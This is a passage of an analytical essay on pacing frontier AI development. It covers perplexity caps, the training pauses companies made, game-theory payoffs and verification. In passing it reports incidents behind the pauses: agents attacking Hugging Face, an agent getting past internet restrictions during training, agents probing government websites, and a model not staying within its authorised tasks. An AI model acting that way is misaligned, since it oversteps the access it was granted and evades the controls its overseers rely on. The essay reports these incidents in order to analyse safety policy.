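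But perplexity would miss most of what RL adds. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that OpenAI's perplexity hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Between GPT-4 and GPT-5, the best ECI score rose by about 24 points, which by Naam's rule of thumb corresponds to software tasks nearly 30 times as long. A limit set just below GPT-4's perplexity in 2023 would have allowed almost all of that progress.

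Pachocki thinks RL and similar methods bring out abilities that pretraining has built, so limits should apply to the base model. Some evidence supports him. In experiments by Khatri and colleagues, the larger base model had the highest ceiling under RL. Yet RL took the same Gemma base model from no successes on one planning problem to succeeding most of the time. If companies agreed to limit only perplexity, they would also have a reason to move more compute into RL. The "other measurements" would therefore have to include tests of the finished model.

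Log-perplexity per token also can't be compared directly between companies that split text into tokens differently. Suppose one company splits a text into 1,000 tokens and its model's log-perplexity is 0.9 per token, while a rival splits the same text into 800 tokens and its model scores 1.1. The totals are 900 and 880, so the rival's model predicts the text better despite its worse score. Dividing the totals by the number of characters instead of tokens would fix this, but companies would also need a shared test text that none of them had trained on.

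### What the companies paused

By the end of 2026, companies had also stopped some of their own work:

| Company and date | Occasion | What stopped | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Its agents' attack on Hugging Face | RL training for models it meant to deploy | Two weeks |
| Anthropic, August | Safety and security problems in tests and training | Outside cybersecurity tests and higher-risk RL environments | Several weeks for the RL environments |
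| OpenAI, September | An agent got past internet restrictions during training | Other training, evaluation and tool use by its most capable models | Open-ended |
| OpenAI, September | GPT-6.1 Astra did not reliably stay within its authorised tasks | Planned public release in October | Shelved |
| Anthropic, November | No incident, according to the company | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks |

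OpenAI kept its largest planned RL run on hold after the two weeks ended and started it on 28 August, the company reported in *Path to Astra* (September 2026). It began releasing GPT-6 Astra six days later. Anthropic described its own measures in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026).

Accounts of the September pause disagree about its cause. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* links it to an agent that consulted an outside chatbot on 20 September. The Associated Press linked it to earlier incidents in which OpenAI's agents had probed US government websites. OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident in additional safeguards. According to Mowshowitz, it had released GPT-6.2 Astra by late November. That release almost certainly required evaluating the model, so at least part of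 the work had resumed within about two months. OpenAI was also selling a successor to the model it had shelved less than two months after that model's planned release date. Reuters reported the shelving in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026).

If task lengths double every four months, they grow by about 8% in two weeks and 27% in six. A pause of two or six weeks could prevent at most that much growth, and only if every company stopped. The EU's postponement of its rules for high-risk uses is by itself 16 months long, and American agencies had 49 months between the December encryption warning and their first deadline.

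The pauses were more useful to the companies themselves. La Nación reports that Anthropic fixed more than 18,000 internal vulnerabilities and moved over 100 employees from capabilities work to alignment and security. A few weeks can be enough to repair a faulty test environment, but a legislature would need longer to respond.

### Rivals who keep going

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) names the main obstacle in its title. Suppose that these numbers describe what a company gains each month, counting both its profits and its share of any safety benefit:

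| | Rival slows down | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Company slows down | 3 | 0 |
| Company races | 4 | 1 |

Whatever its rival does, the company gains one more by racing than by slowing down. If both companies reason this way, each gets 1, although each could have had 3 if both had slowed down.

Verification can remove the incentive to cheat on a slowdown if it exposes violations soon enough. In a 24-month slowdown, a company that complies gets a payoff of 72. A company that races in secret for L months gets 4 a month until its rival finds out and races too, then 1 a month, for a total of 24 + 3L. Cheating is the better choice only if it stays hidden for more than 16 months. If an early lead is worth 10 a month instead of 4, the total becomes 24 + 9L, and cheating is the better choice after little more than five months. Inspectors therefore have to catch violations faster when companies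 believe a lead is more decisive.

RL makes a slowdown harder to verify, because from outside a data centre, generating rollouts looks much like serving customers. Evaluators inside a company can tell the difference if they have enough access. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz credits Anthropic and OpenAI for letting evaluators in but says neither has provided the full employee-like access it promised, partly to protect trade secrets. METR's assessment of Anthropic is heavily redacted, which shows that much may still be hidden from outsiders. An agreement between governments would also need inspectors in Chinese laboratories.

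Amodei rejects a full pause partly because an authoritarian state might reach powerful AI first. A partial slowdown carries the same risk to a smaller degree. A rival that is four months behind and keeps its pace would catch up in eight months if the leaders halved theirs. Amodei answers that the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions, and he supports laws that would restrict China's access to advanced chips. Mowshowitz thinks the lead is larger than Amodei does. Followers may also slow down without any agreement if they depend on learning from the leaders' models.

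### Idle chips and delayed cures

A second objection is that companies would keep collecting chips during a pause and use them all afterwards. If available compute grows fivefold a year, a company that trains nothing for six months can make its next run 2.2 times as large. At 15.5 points per tenfold increase in compute, that adds 5.4 points at once, the same amount compute would have contributed over those six months. The pause would delay this part of progress without reducing it, and society would face a jump instead of a gradual rise. The pause would set back algorithmic progress more, but only if researchers also stopped running small experiments.

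This is a strong objection to a pause with a fixed end date. It is weaker against the checkpoints in Amodei's plan, as described in NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI*, because a company whose model reached a capability threshold would need evidence of specific safety properties before advancing it further. A company with more chips would reach the checkpoint sooner but would still need that evidence to pass. Such a system depends on tests that capable models cannot fool, and Pachocki expects current auditing methods to become easier to fool.

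Delay also harms people whose diseases AI could have cured. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years. Whether a delay is worth that harm depends on how much risk it removes. If safe AI would bring equal benefits in each of the next 50 years and a catastrophe would destroy all of them, giving up one year of benefits is worthwhile when it lowers the chance of catastrophe by more than about two percentage points. This calculation does not account for the fact that the harm falls on the people who would have been cured that year, for the sake of everyone else's safety.

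### Asking others to slow down

In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its safety policy and dropped a pledge to pause development by itself if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new version, it would not pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. In September, Amodei again made no promise to slow down alone, as Infobae noted, while METR was measuring faster progress at his company.

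The acceleration is the first of Amodei's two reasons for pacing, and he argues that only coordination would let companies take more time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". His argument fits the prisoner's dilemma, but it also lets a company continue at full speed for as long as others refuse to coordinate. The six-week delay to pretraining, which came after METR published its results, is a small exception.

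Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organisation, judges Anthropic by its lobbying. He says the only federal bill it had supported would have overridden some state laws and limited the government's power to block dangerous models. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, said the draft bill left out ideas such as pacing because the company was still working out how to put them into law. His reply appears in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. In his November essay, Amodei said federal rules should be a minimum that states can exceed, and promised to make passing his proposals a priority.

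Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump has refused to slow down because "whoever wins AI wins". The Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times called Amodei's plan an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve an American monopoly. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, which earns more when developers train more, had said in June 2025 that he disagreed with almost everything Amodei says about AI, and that the way to make it safe is to develop it in the open. By contrast, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have introduced a bill that would ban AI beyond human intellectual ability and pause advanced AI development until federal rules exist.

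The main agreement so far between the companies and the US government is the White House accord of 29 September, which Trump signed with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*. It is voluntary, no court can enforce it, and none of these measures limits the pace of development. Altman hopes the companies will discuss perplexity limits under the accord's promise to develop common safety standards. When OpenAI published its proposal, no other developer had publicly agreed to such a limit.
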